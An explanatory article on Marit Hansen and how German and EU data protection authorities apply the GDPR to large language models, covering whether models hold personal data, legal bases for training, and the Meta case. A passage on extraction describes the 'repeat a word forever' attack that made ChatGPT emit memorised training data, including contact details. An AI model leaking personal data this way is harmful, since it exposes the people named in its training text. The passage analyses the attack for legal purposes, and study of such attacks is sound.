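# Marit Hansen on applying the GDPR to AI systems and large language models

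## Who is Marit Hansen, and what does the GDPR have to do with AI?

Marit Hansen is a German computer scientist who became data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, in September 2015. The commissioner heads the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (ULD), the independent body that enforces data protection law against companies and public offices in the state. The main law it enforces is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Commission first published in draft in 2012 and which has applied throughout the European Union since 25 May 2018. The GDPR applies wherever an organisation processes information about people, whatever technology it uses, so it covers AI even though the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the final text.

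Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit the GDPR's rules badly. Developers train them on huge collections of text that mention many real people, and the models can produce statements about a person that nobody wrote and that may be false. Supervisory authorities have had to work out how the regulation applies in such cases. Hansen has taken part in that work as head of the ULD and, for 15½ months in 2023 and 2024, as chair of the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the conference of Germany's independent federal and state supervisory authorities.

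### The GDPR in a few concepts

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), a guide to AI for companies and public bodies (the DSK guide), warns that many features besides names and addresses can link information to a person. Processing means doing almost anything with such data, including collecting, storing and deleting them.

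The organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is the controller, and it is responsible for complying with the GDPR. An organisation that runs an AI application on its own servers, only for its own purposes, is normally the sole controller. If it rents the application as a cloud service, the provider is often its processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf under a contract. Two organisations can also be joint controllers, for instance when they pool their data to train an application together.

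A controller needs a legal basis to process personal data. Article 6 lists six, including the data subject's consent, the performance of a contract, a public task laid down in law, and legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, the controller must weigh its own or a third party's interests against those of the data subject.

Besides having a legal basis, controllers must follow the principles of Article 5. They must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently. They must collect it for specific purposes, take no more than those purposes require, keep it accurate, delete it once the purpose has lapsed, and secure it against loss and misuse. They must also be able to prove that they do all this. A developer that gathers as much text as it can find for a model with open-ended uses will have trouble naming a specific purpose or showing that it took only what it needed. Accuracy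 is also difficult, because a language model generates likely text rather than looking up facts.

Data subjects have the right to ask the controller what data it holds about them, to have wrong data corrected, to have data erased under certain conditions, and to object to some kinds of processing. If the controller does not respond properly, they can complain to a supervisory authority, which can investigate, issue warnings and reprimands, order changes to the processing, or impose a fine.

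### Where personal data enter a chatbot

Take an invented case. A letting agency in Kiel, the state capital, uses a cloud-based chatbot to draft letters to its tenants.

The model may have been trained on personal data long before the agency signed up. The provider used text from the web, which may have included a newspaper report naming one of the tenants. The agency had no say in this. In the DSK guide, the authorities acknowledge that organisations using AI rarely have influence over training, but they still suggest that these organisations ask whether the provider used personal data and, if so, on what legal basis. An organisation using AI must also make sure that faults in the training do not affect the processing for which it is responsible.

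Training a model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called its parameters, and regulators disagree about whether those numbers can themselves be personal data about the tenant. The DSK left the question open in May 2024. In one of its examples, a development team asks a chatbot to find errors in code that contains no personal data. In the DSK's view, the team still has to check whether the model contains personal data.

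Personal data most obviously enter the system through the prompt. An employee types in the tenant's name, address and rent arrears, and the agency is the controller for that step. In what the DSK calls a closed system, the data stay in a sealed technical environment with a small circle of users, and the provider does not train on them. In an open system, typically a cloud service that anyone can reach over the internet, the data leave the agency's protected area. Depending on the design, the application may use them to answer other people's queries, and they often go to countries outside the EU. The DSK therefore prefers closed systems. The login and the stored prompt history also contain data about the employee, and the DSK wants users to decide for themselves whether the service keeps that history.

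Finally, the output can contain false personal data. Suppose the draft letter says that the tenant's previous landlord evicted her, when he did not. The agency now has a false claim about her that no one entered. Many providers warn users to check results, but in the DSK's reading such a warning does not remove the tenant's right to have the error corrected.

The DSK requires a legal basis for every step at which an AI application processes personal data. A single letter to a tenant can therefore raise several legal questions, which different organisations may have to answer. A lawful prompt does not make unlawful training lawful, and it is debated whether unlawful training makes a later prompt unlawful.

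### A computer scientist in a legal office

Hansen came to the post with a technical background. She earned a diploma in computer science in 1995, has worked on privacy and security since, and was deputy commissioner for seven years before becoming commissioner, according to *Marit Hansen*, a speaker profile from the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) conference. Another profile, *Ms. Marit Hansen*, also lists her membership of the German government's Data Ethics Commission and an honorary doctorate from Karlstad University in Sweden for her contribution to education and research on privacy-enhancing technologies.

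Both profiles give her focus as data protection by design and by default, which Article 25 of the GDPR requires. "By design" means that controllers build safeguards into a system from the start, and "by default" means that its standard settings limit processing to the data each purpose requires. Hansen also belongs to a working group on data protection engineering at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Someone with this background will tend to ask whether an AI system was built so that anyone could comply with the rules, as well as whether a rule forbids it. That matters for language models because decisions about training data are hard to reverse.

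The state parliament elects the commissioner. In 2015, the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Pirates and the SSW, the party of the Danish and Frisian minorities, nominated Hansen (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz*, 2015). She succeeded Thilo Weichert, whom the state premier, Torsten Albig, called Germany's best-known data protection advocate (*Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert*, 2015). In 2020, the Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP joined the Social Democrats, Greens and SSW in proposing her again (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz*, 2020).

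Hansen may have left office by December 2026. The ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), the annual report published in April, names her as commissioner and head of the authority. But on 30 September, n-tv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026) reported that someone named Ambrock was soon to become state data protection commissioner. The item ran in the regional section for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, six years after Hansen's second nomination, so it very probably concerns her post.

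Most of the ULD's daily work has little to do with language models. In 2024 it received 1,628 written complaints, a record at the time, and passed on 301 that fell outside its jurisdiction. More than a fifth of the complaints concerned video surveillance, according to the ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2025), and many of these came from neighbours who felt watched. The authority issued 29 warnings, seven reprimands, two orders and three fines that year. Its workload grew in 2025, when it received more than 2,200 reports of violations and issued five fines totalling more than €280,000, according to MLex's *Schleswig-Holstein sees 40% increase in reports of data offenses* (2026).

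### The ULD, the DSK and the European board

The ULD's jurisdiction is largely limited to Schleswig-Holstein. Under the GDPR, the authority in the EU country where a company has its main establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. For big AI providers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, that is the Irish authority. A state commissioner who wants to influence how the GDPR applies to these companies therefore has to work largely through joint bodies.

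In Germany that body is the DSK. Its members try to apply data protection law uniformly, and they publish resolutions, decisions and guides to that end. The chair normally changes each January; Baden-Württemberg holds it in 2026, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026). At EU level, the supervisory authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Germany's many authorities share one representative there, so Hansen has no vote of her own.

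The publications of these bodies differ in legal force. Article 59 of the GDPR requires each authority to report on its activities every year, and the ULD submits its report to the state parliament. The report is not legally binding, but it shows how an authority with the power to fine interprets the law, so a company in Schleswig-Holstein would be unwise to ignore it. An order or a fine against a particular controller is binding, and the controller can challenge it in court.

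A DSK guide is not binding. The DSK cannot fine anyone, since the GDPR gives that power to the individual authorities. But a guide has more practical weight than its legal status suggests, because controllers can learn from it what all of these authorities are likely to look for.

An EDPB opinion goes further, although it creates no direct duties for companies. Any supervisory authority can ask the board for an opinion on a question of general importance under Article 64, as happened with AI models in 2024. If an authority does not follow the opinion, another authority concerned or the European Commission can bring the matter back to the board, which can then adopt a binding decision under Article 65. Courts can disagree with all of these texts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the GDPR means.

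The German part of this structure may change. Tageblatt's *Hamburg drängt auf einheitliche Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026) describes a plan under which companies and researchers active in several states would deal with only one authority. A reform of the GDPR is also under discussion in Brussels, according to heise online's *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors*, an interview with the DSK's 2026 chair, Tobias Keber.

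### How the DSK guide came about

Hansen's authority chaired the DSK through 2023, and Bremen was due to chair it for all of 2024. But Bremen's commissioner, Imke Sommer, left in January to become president of the state's court of audit. Schleswig-Holstein resumed the chair at the end of that month until Alexander Roßnagel of Hesse could take over on 16 May (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024). In her foreword to the ULD's report on 2024, Hansen puts the total at 15½ months, longer than any previous chairmanship.

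The DSK published its AI guide on 6 May 2024, ten days before the handover. The ULD's *Themen in Mai 2024* (2024) also lists a DSK position, published two days after the guide, on which German bodies should enforce the EU's new AI Act. Hansen was chair when the guide appeared, but its press release, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Künstliche Intelligenz datenschutzkonform einsetzen* (2024), credits the drafting to the DSK's AI taskforce under the commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate. The release does not quote Hansen and mentions the ULD only as the chair's contact address.

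The taskforce had already presented the Hambach Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in 2019. This statement of principle sets out seven requirements, including that AI must not turn people into mere objects, that its workings must be explainable and that it must avoid discrimination. By May 2024 the taskforce was also examining ChatGPT under data protection law. The guide is more practical than the declaration. The DSK compares it to a checklist, and it covers how an organisation chooses, introduces and uses an AI application, with language models as the main case.

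The DSK wrote the guide primarily for controllers that want to use AI. Developers and providers can learn from it only indirectly, by seeing what their customers should ask for, and the DSK says that developing applications and training models are not its focus. The guide therefore has a good deal to offer a company deciding whether it may introduce a chatbot in its personnel department, but little for one that wants to train a model on web pages. The DSK also did not intend it as an exhaustive list of requirements.

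The authorities promised to update the guide, but the text in circulation is still Version 1.0. They have since supplemented it with a new DSK guide to AI systems that comply with data protection law. North Rhine-Westphalia's authority, LDI NRW, has a chapter on the new guide in its report for 2025, the *31. Bericht*.

### Whose view is it?

Hansen's own views are the ones she has signed or voiced herself, in forewords, talks, interviews and articles. The ULD's annual reports carry her name on the title page and she answers for them, but most chapters are unsigned and use "we", which makes it easy to attribute the authority's views to her. The ULD's report on 2024, for instance, describes data protection by design as still in its infancy. That sounds very much like Hansen, but it appears in a chapter after her signed foreword, so it counts as the authority's view.

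Texts by the DSK and the EDPB are less direct evidence of what Hansen thinks. They record what many authorities could agree on, and a commissioner who helped to adopt one may have wanted something stricter or milder on any given point. If Hansen has addressed the same question in her own name, her words take precedence. Otherwise, the joint text shows only the position that her authority shared with the others.

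## Does a trained language model contain personal data?

Some developers publish their models' parameters as files that anyone can download. If the parameters include personal data, every company that keeps a copy is storing personal data, and anyone who passes a copy on is disclosing that data. Both would need a legal basis. People named in the training text could also exercise their rights over the model itself. If the parameters contain no personal data, the GDPR matters only when personal data goes into a prompt or comes out in an answer.

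Hansen raised the question of whether a trained model contains personal data before most German authorities had taken a position. One slide in *AI and Data Protection*, her keynote at a summer school in Oslo in August 2023, is headed "AI Model – personal data?" (Hansen, 2023). Apart from the heading, it contains only a link to a 2018 paper in a Royal Society journal by Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards. They argued that the law may have to treat some models as personal data, because attackers can recover information about people in the training data. The slide does not show whether Hansen agreed. Her authority, the ULD, set out a position in its report on 2024.

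### When information identifies someone

Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify that person, directly or indirectly. Relevant factors include the cost and time required, the technology available at the time of processing, and its likely development.

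The ULD explains the test with short descriptions of people. "Man, 43 years old" identifies nobody. "Woman, former Federal Chancellor" identifies Angela Merkel without naming her, since Germany has had only one. For "Woman, former federal minister", a reader would need more information to identify her, such as the dates of her term. It then matters who has that information, who could realistically get it, and how much work identification would take.

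For a language model, the test raises the questions of whether the parameters hold information about a person at all and whether anyone could extract it with reasonable effort. The authorities in Hamburg and Kiel disagreed on both.

### Hamburg's thesis

Hamburg's supervisory authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, starts from the difference between a model and the system around it, which in a chatbot includes an interface, filters and often a database or web search. The paper applies its claim only to the model and accepts that the GDPR covers personal data passing through the system, above all in the output.

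The technical premise is that a model stores relationships between fragments of text rather than the text itself. Software splits the training text into these fragments, called tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and replaces each with a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's parameters until they capture how tokens relate to one another in different contexts. After "Mü", "ller" may be more likely than "he", which would make *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The model generates a sentence such as "Mia Müller has lied" from these probabilities rather than looking it up. Hamburg also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key restores the complete training text.

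Hamburg takes its legal premise from rulings in which the Court of Justice treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. In Hamburg's reading, each of these points to a particular person or gives information about that person's circumstances, while tokens and the relationships between them do neither. Hamburg therefore concludes that the information in the model does not "relate" to anyone, so there is no need to ask who could identify whom.

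Hamburg also responded to researchers who have made models reproduce training data, arguing that a match might be a coincidence. It added that the Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. An extraction attack requires expertise and money, and checking the result requires training data that developers rarely publish. Deliberately getting round a developer's safeguards could also be an offence under German law.

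The HmbBfDI therefore concludes that merely storing a model is not processing, and that people can exercise their rights only over a system's input and output. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in October 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report. The HmbBfDI still told controllers to protect their systems against extraction.

Hamburg's argument is weakest where it moves from single tokens to the whole model. Nobody contends that the token "ller" is information about Mia Müller, but neither is any of the numbers that stand for single characters in a text file about her. The information lies in how they are combined. A model's billions of parameters must likewise be considered together, by asking whether they lead it to produce a true statement about her when prompted. Hamburg is right that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set. But the GDPR protects each individual,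 so a person whose details do come out is not helped by the fact that most other people's do not.

### The ULD's position

In its unsigned chapter "Die KI zaubert nicht" (roughly "AI doesn't do magic"), the ULD holds that the presence of personal data in language models cannot be ruled out across the board. Based on current research, it assumes that a model trained on personal data retains information about those data, because models represent information in complex ways and it has been proven that training data can be extracted.

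The ULD also considered alignment, which means training a model to follow given rules, such as refusing requests for private addresses. It finds that, on the evidence so far, this training does not reliably stop a model from processing or giving out personal data.

This is a more cautious position than "every language model contains personal data". Information that remains in a model may still not be personal data in law if nobody is reasonably likely to extract it and link it to a person. The ULD's wording allows for such a model, but it is incompatible with Hamburg's claim that the answer is the same for all language models.

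The two views differ in practice if the letting agency in Kiel stops using a cloud service and downloads a model to its own server. In Hamburg's 2024 view, the download doesn't matter under data protection law, and the agency's duties begin when somebody types in a tenant's name. In the ULD's view, using a language model and passing it on must both comply with data protection law, even if the agency intends to use it without any personal data, so the agency would have to consider the people in the training text before using the model to write its first letter.

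The ULD does not conclude that the agency must do without the model, because filters and other measures in the system around the model can lower the risk or even make lawful use possible. The two authorities were always close on this point. A harder problem is that the agency has to assess a risk it knows very little about. The ULD acknowledges that often only the provider knows what went into the training data and what the developers optimised the model for.

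### What can be extracted

Hamburg's paper and *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), a presentation by two members of the federal data protection authority, cite the same experiment. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it started producing other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. To identify the copied text, the researchers compared the output with about nine terabytes of text from sources that developers commonly use for training. They spent around $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages, some of which contained people's contact details.

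The HmbBfDI objects that the $200 covers only the queries and leaves out the expertise, the working time and the nine terabytes of data. Researchers do need these to prove extraction scientifically, but someone who wants a stranger's telephone number can check it by calling, without proving that it came from the training data.

The experiment also supports the ULD's position on alignment. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant, and one odd instruction was enough to get past that training. The numbers come from a 2023 chatbot, and developers usually block this kind of attack once they hear of it, so the numbers are not a reliable estimate for 2026 models.

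The legal scholar Pesch, in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI*, wrote in August 2025 that researchers had extracted training data, including personal data, from all relevant pretrained language models. Pesch concedes that no efficient method exists for doing this systematically, and that nobody can foresee how much personal data could be extracted from existing models. But a simple question beginning "Who is" can be enough to extract personal data from a chatbot.

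Pesch concludes from this that a model from which someone could extract data may still be anonymous under the GDPR if identification is improbable. The GDPR recognises only two categories, personal and anonymous, but its words "reasonably likely" allow for degrees of anonymity in the technical sense. For publicly available general-purpose models, identification is highly probable or even certain, since researchers keep trying to extract personal data and succeeding. Pesch counts a 2025 paper by Nolte, Finck and Meding among the works that agree. They argue that even a small amount of memorised personal data usually brings a model within data protection law.

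One identifiable person is enough to make the GDPR apply, so the amount a model has memorised matters less for the definition of personal data than at the next stage, when a controller has to show how great the risk is and what it has done about it. Pesch makes a similar distinction. A company that uses an existing model for a particular task usually adds little to the risk that someone will identify people from that model, and a transcription feature in a messaging app is far less likely to reveal training data than an open chatbot.

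### The European board's test and Hamburg's retreat

The Irish authority put this question to the EDPB in September 2024, and the board answered in Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. Supervisory authorities must judge the anonymity of each model individually, considering whether someone could extract personal data from it directly and whether queries could produce personal data. The developer has to show that the likelihood of either is insignificant. According to the HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), its annual report for 2025, a model must also remain anonymous for as long as it is in use, so a test at the end of training is not enough.

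The ULD regards the opinion as confirming its view, and on the central point it does, because a case-by-case test would make no sense if models could never contain personal data. Bortnikov and Gosten also note that the position that models are "always anonymous" contradicts the opinion. But the board did not declare language models to be personal data in general, and a developer with good evidence may still prove that a particular model is anonymous.

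Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) expressly abandoned its thesis in May 2025, at a hearing before the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on Meta's plans for AI training. The authority's own account of the hearing does not mention this. It writes that the EDPB opinion "replaces" the impulse its theses had given to the debate, without calling them wrong. It still maintains that the risks to people arise mainly in the system rather than from the mere existence of a model.

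In practice, however, the HmbBfDI no longer applies the thesis that models store no personal data, whatever its representative said in Cologne. It examined LLMoin, a text assistant for Hamburg's administration, by the standard of the EDPB opinion. It found that filters and standing instructions to the model sufficiently limited the risk of someone unlawfully extracting personal data from it, given that only a limited group of staff could use the system. It also writes of Meta's training that the data of millions of users have flowed irrevocably into the model. An authority that still held the thesis would probably not write this.

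The DSK left the question open in its guide but has since moved towards the same view. In a resolution calling for new legislation, the DSK (2025) listed the processing of personal data memorised in operating AI models among the matters lawmakers might regulate. The authorities would have no reason to ask for such a rule if they thought no model contained personal data.

### The federal consultation

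Opinion outside the authorities remains divided. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner, opened a public consultation on 10 July 2025. Her authority, BfDI (2025), started from the premise that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. It asked seven questions about memorisation and one open question to gather practical experience with the consequences.

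The authority evaluated 30 responses, more than half of them from business. Bortnikov and Gosten report that one sixth of respondents thought a language model could never be anonymous and another sixth thought it always was. The remaining two thirds wanted to judge each case by its risk. Thirty-seven percent of respondents called the danger of extraction real or high, and 27% called it low. A further 16% thought protective measures reduced it, 11% said it varied, and 9% held that the output is newly generated and so not personal data. Even public bodies disagreed. One wrote that it treats language models as not anonymous in principle, and another that a model is a mathematical abstraction and always anonymous.

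These are the opinions of organisations that chose to respond, many with an interest in the answer, so they don't measure how often models give out personal data. A third of respondents concluded from the available tests that the remaining risk was extremely low. But 28% thought such tests reveal little about whether a model is anonymous, and the same share said that no tool finds every risk. If these respondents are right, developers will struggle to produce the proof that the EDPB demands.

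Bitkom (2025), the association of Germany's digital industry, set out the position of business at the greatest length. It argued that models are not databases, because storing data means recording them so that someone can retrieve them in their original format, whereas a model encodes statistical relationships. Bitkom rates the risk of malicious extraction under realistic conditions as very low. The internet industry association eco added that trained models usually no longer have access to the raw data, and compared their processing with the use of anonymised data.

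Bitkom's point about databases is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Bitkom draws, because the GDPR's definition of personal data does not depend on format. A reworded fact about someone is still a fact about that person, so Bortnikov and Gosten also count paraphrases as memorisation.

Bitkom acknowledges that a model can reproduce widely known information about public figures, but argues that such people have different expectations of privacy. Those expectations may matter when a controller balances interests, but information about politicians is still personal data, as the ULD's example of the former chancellor shows. By Bitkom's own criteria, a model is anonymous only if, among other things, it gives out no stable personal content, and few general chatbots would meet that condition. *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen*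 (2025), the response of the digital policy association D64, explains why, since strict anonymisation could deprive language models of their central function of representing and connecting knowledge about the real world.

The federal authority also asked whether a model processes memorised data every time it calculates an answer, even if the answer names nobody. Bitkom said no and compared the model to a calculator, which applies internal rules to whatever the user enters. It warned that a broader reading would bring even spelling checkers under the GDPR. The calculator comparison only works if the parameters contain no personal data, since a calculator's rules do not derive from texts about people. But Bitkom has identified a real difficulty, because if every calculation counts as processing all the personal data a model has memorised, even a request for a cake recipe needs a legal basis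 for processing data about unrelated people.

### A definition in motion

On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice held in case C-413/23 P that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The comments were personal data for the agency, which could match the codes to names, but might not be for a recipient without any reasonable means of doing so.

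By this reasoning, whether a language model contains personal data depends partly on who holds the model and what they can do with it. This helps developers less than it may seem, because Deloitte lacked the list of names, while anyone who can run a language model can ask it about people and may need no further information to identify them.

The EDPB has been preparing guidelines on pseudonymisation and on anonymisation, and the ULD is helping to write both. A consultation version of the pseudonymisation guidelines came out in early 2025, and the ULD then expected the anonymisation guidelines to be finished within the year. It defended the slow pace on the grounds that publication cannot be undone if data published as anonymous turn out to identify people. A model's parameters likewise cannot be recalled once others have downloaded them.

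The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use. Nor would it become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The second part is hard to reconcile with the Court's 2023 ruling that vehicle identification numbers can be personal data, indirectly, even for a manufacturer that only passes them on to businesses able to identify the owner. A developer that publishes a model might use the new wording to argue that others alone are responsible for what they extract from it.

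In its report on 2025, the ULD criticises this change for its fundamental effects. It writes that the Commission may only have wanted to clarify the law by referring to the Court's findings, but that if so, the drafting is flawed because the definition does not match what the Court said. The Court's existing clarifications could lose their meaning, and judges would have to rebuild part of the case law. The HmbBfDI also objects, arguing that a new definition is too fundamental for a package meant to cut bureaucracy. When the ULD's report appeared in April 2026, the proposal was still in the legislative process. The ULD wanted to discuss larger reforms instead in the Commission's "digital fitness check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together.

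## On what legal basis may AI be trained and used?

Anyone who trains or runs an AI model with personal data needs a legal basis. In her Oslo keynote in August 2023, Hansen headed one slide "GDPR: Is it always Art. 6 (1) f?", referring to the provision on legitimate interests. On the next slide, she added a caveat about the right to object under Article 21, asking "Is that kind of opt-out an option in practice?" She answers neither question on the slides, but she seems to doubt that the opt-out is practical. Regulators, a German court and EU lawmakers have all had to deal with that issue since.

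### Why developers rely on legitimate interests

Article 6 of the GDPR bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks, so they usually need a law that assigns them the task. A private developer has more options in theory. It could ask for consent, but consent must be specific and informed, and people can withdraw it at any time. A developer that collects billions of web pages cannot realistically obtain consent from everyone mentioned on them. It could also rely on a contract, but only for processing that is necessary to serve the person who signed it. That may justify processing a subscriber's prompt, but not training on a newspaper report about a stranger.

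A controller relying on legitimate interests needs neither contact with the data subject nor a special law, but it has to weigh the interests on both sides and deal with objections. Under Article 21, people must base an objection on their particular situation, and the controller can refuse if it shows compelling grounds for continuing, so the right is weaker than the word "opt-out" suggests. People can also object only if they know that someone is using their data. A platform that trains on its own users' posts can notify them all, but a person named in an old news report will probably never hear from the developer that copied it. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, from ztfr.eu, points out that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once the data are in a trained model.

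Legitimate interests are not enough for sensitive data. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters unless an exception applies, for instance because the person has given explicit consent or has manifestly made the data public. Any large collection of web text contains such data, and few developers can filter all of it out beforehand.

### The inquiry into OpenAI

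German authorities began questioning OpenAI about ChatGPT in April 2023. The company had no main establishment in the EU at the time, so all data protection authorities were competent and none took the lead. In Germany, as Hansen explained in Oslo, that meant every state authority. For a short period, Hansen, as commissioner of a small northern state, could therefore investigate OpenAI directly. She advised the authorities to harmonise their approaches, for example through joint questionnaires.

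Their questions covered the data protection principles, the lawfulness of processing, data subjects' rights, and data protection by design and by default. They also covered the protection of children, data transfers, the use of ChatGPT by other services or companies, and the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Hansen told the news agency AFP at the time that the authorities wanted to verify that OpenAI had carried out such an assessment and had the risks under control. The ULD published the questions on its website and gave the request a separate chapter in its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024), among selected results of its audits and consultations.

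The EDPB also set up a task force in April 2023 to coordinate the national investigations. In its May 2024 report, the task force noted that OpenAI relied on legitimate interests for training on text from the web. It left the pending investigations to determine whether this was lawful, but named safeguards that could help OpenAI's case, such as excluding sources like public social media profiles.

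By then the German authorities had lost much of their leverage. OpenAI had opened an establishment in Ireland in February 2024, and the Irish authority took the lead for processing from that point on. Italy's authority, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, later found violations of the GDPR. No German authority appears to have published a final decision, and it is unclear whether they formally closed the inquiry. In its report on 2024, Thuringia's authority still titled its chapter on the subject "interim report of the ChatGPT TaskForce" (TLfDI's *7. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz nach der DS-GVO 2024* (2025)).

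### What an organisation using AI has to check

The authorities gave more guidance to organisations that use AI. In its May 2024 guide, the Datenschutzkonferenz tells them to define an application's purpose before introducing it, because otherwise no one can check whether the processing is necessary for that purpose. The legal basis depends on the purpose and on who is acting, so an application in a personnel department may need a different basis from one in a hospital or one that serves consumers.

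The letting agency in Kiel can probably rely on the tenancy contract when it has a chatbot draft a reminder about unpaid rent, provided that the chatbot needs the details it receives. The contract would be a much weaker basis for using the chatbot to rank all tenants by how likely they are to fall behind. A public housing office might not be able to rely on its general statutory task alone, because the guide says that public bodies processing citizens' data with AI may need a specific law that addresses the risks, depending on how intensive the processing is.

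The agency must also find out whether the provider trains on what its staff type in and the answers they receive. If the agency cannot switch this off and personal data are involved, the training needs its own legal basis. The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore prefers applications that do not use this material for training. This is one reason it prefers closed systems to open ones. Another is that an open system with internet access may link data to a person or add to what the agency already knows about them. Organisations that pool data as joint controllers still each need their own legal basis, and the transfer of data between them needs one too.

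A closed system leaves the agency with fewer processing steps to justify, but it does not change how the provider trained the model. The DSK wrote that lawful training "can play a role" in choosing an application. It also requires organisations like the agency to keep faults in the training from affecting their own processing, but does not explain there how they could do this if the training was unlawful.

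Processing personal data without a legal basis can lead to large fines, whatever software a company uses. In its report on 2025, the ULD describes fines totalling more than €250,000 against three banks that had analysed customer data without a legal basis, which made up most of the sum it imposed in fines that year. A bank has to process payments to run an account, but this does not entitle it to analyse the payment data in every possible way. A company that wants to run its existing customer files through a language model faces the same problem, because collecting data lawfully for one purpose does not settle whether it may use them for another.

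### The European board's three steps

In Opinion 28/2024, which also sets out its test for anonymous models, the EDPB confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interests, but only if they pass a three-step test. The ULD considers this test especially important in practice. A developer might, for example, want to train a chatbot on public profiles from a social network.

The developer first has to name an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. Building a conversational assistant qualifies, and the board gives it as an example. "Improving AI" would probably be too vague, and keeping the profiles in case they turn out to be useful would not qualify.

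The developer then has to show that it needs the profiles. If it could build an equally good assistant from text without personal data, or from far fewer profiles, it must do that. An authority may question that need, because a chatbot has to learn how people write, but it is less obvious that it has to learn who wrote what. A developer that removes names and contact details before training is in a stronger position than one that copies entire profiles.

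Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against those of the people in the profiles, and much depends on what those people could reasonably expect. The board looks at the privacy settings, the nature of the service, the relationship between the person and the developer, and whether people know that their data are online. It does not accept that people must expect AI training merely because their profile is public. Somebody who set up a public profile in 2012 to find old school friends could hardly have foreseen that it would be used to train a chatbot, least of all by a company with no connection to the network.

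Safeguards can tip this balance, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The board's examples include an opt-out that people can use without giving reasons, a reasonable interval between collecting the data and training on them, and respect for websites' technical signals against automated copying of their pages (scraping). An unconditional opt-out before training begins would let people keep their data out of the model without having to argue about their particular situation. This would meet part of Hansen's concern, but it would not help people who never learn of the opt-out.

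The board did not rule on any particular model, and two authorities could apply these steps to the same training set and disagree. The ULD regards this flexibility as an advantage because the criteria allow for the circumstances of each case and for rapid technical change. In its view, the opinion also shows that data protection and responsible AI innovation are not opposites. The flexibility may be less welcome to a developer that has to decide on an expensive training run before any authority has looked at it.

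### When unlawful training affects later use

In the same opinion, the EDPB said that if a developer had no valid legal basis for training a model, the consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data and on who uses it.

If the model still contains personal data and the developer continues to use it, the authority must examine case by case how far the original violation affects the later processing. If a different company uses the model, that company must have checked appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully. For this check, the board mentions the source of the data and whether an authority or court has found a violation. The DSK suggests that the agency in Kiel ask about training, and the board's position makes this closer to a duty, although a letting agency can't be expected to audit a language model. If the developer has demonstrably made the model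 anonymous, however, the earlier violation does not affect later use.

The ULD therefore warns developers to make sure that training is lawful from the start, so as not to create "possibly insurmountable" obstacles to later use. It does not claim that unlawful training always rules out deployment. But the risk is serious, since supervisory authorities can order a developer to delete unlawfully processed data and, according to the board, even the model itself if lesser measures are not enough.

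Hansen had raised the subject in Oslo, where one of her slides covered orders by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and linked to an article on why it was forcing companies to destroy algorithms along with the improperly obtained data used to build them. Her closing slide asked how to achieve "that those who ignore the law are better off", evidently leaving out a "not". If violations had no consequences for the finished model, a developer that trained first and dealt with legal objections later would have an advantage over one that waited for legal advice. But deleting a model also harms customers who had no part in the violation, so authorities are reluctant to order it.

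### Meta in Cologne

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the balancing test to public profiles. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction. The court refused it on 23 May.

The court held that Meta could rely on legitimate interests because it saw no less intrusive way for Meta to achieve its aim as effectively. It accepted that the training would involve a large amount of data, including data about children and other third parties in users' posts, but found that Meta had considerably reduced the impact. Meta had told users about its plans, and they could prevent the use of their data by objecting or by making their posts private. The data would also exclude identifiers such as users' names or email addresses. On sensitive data,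 the court drew on the case law on search engines, reasoning that for third parties the prohibition in Article 9 applies only once the person concerned asks for removal.

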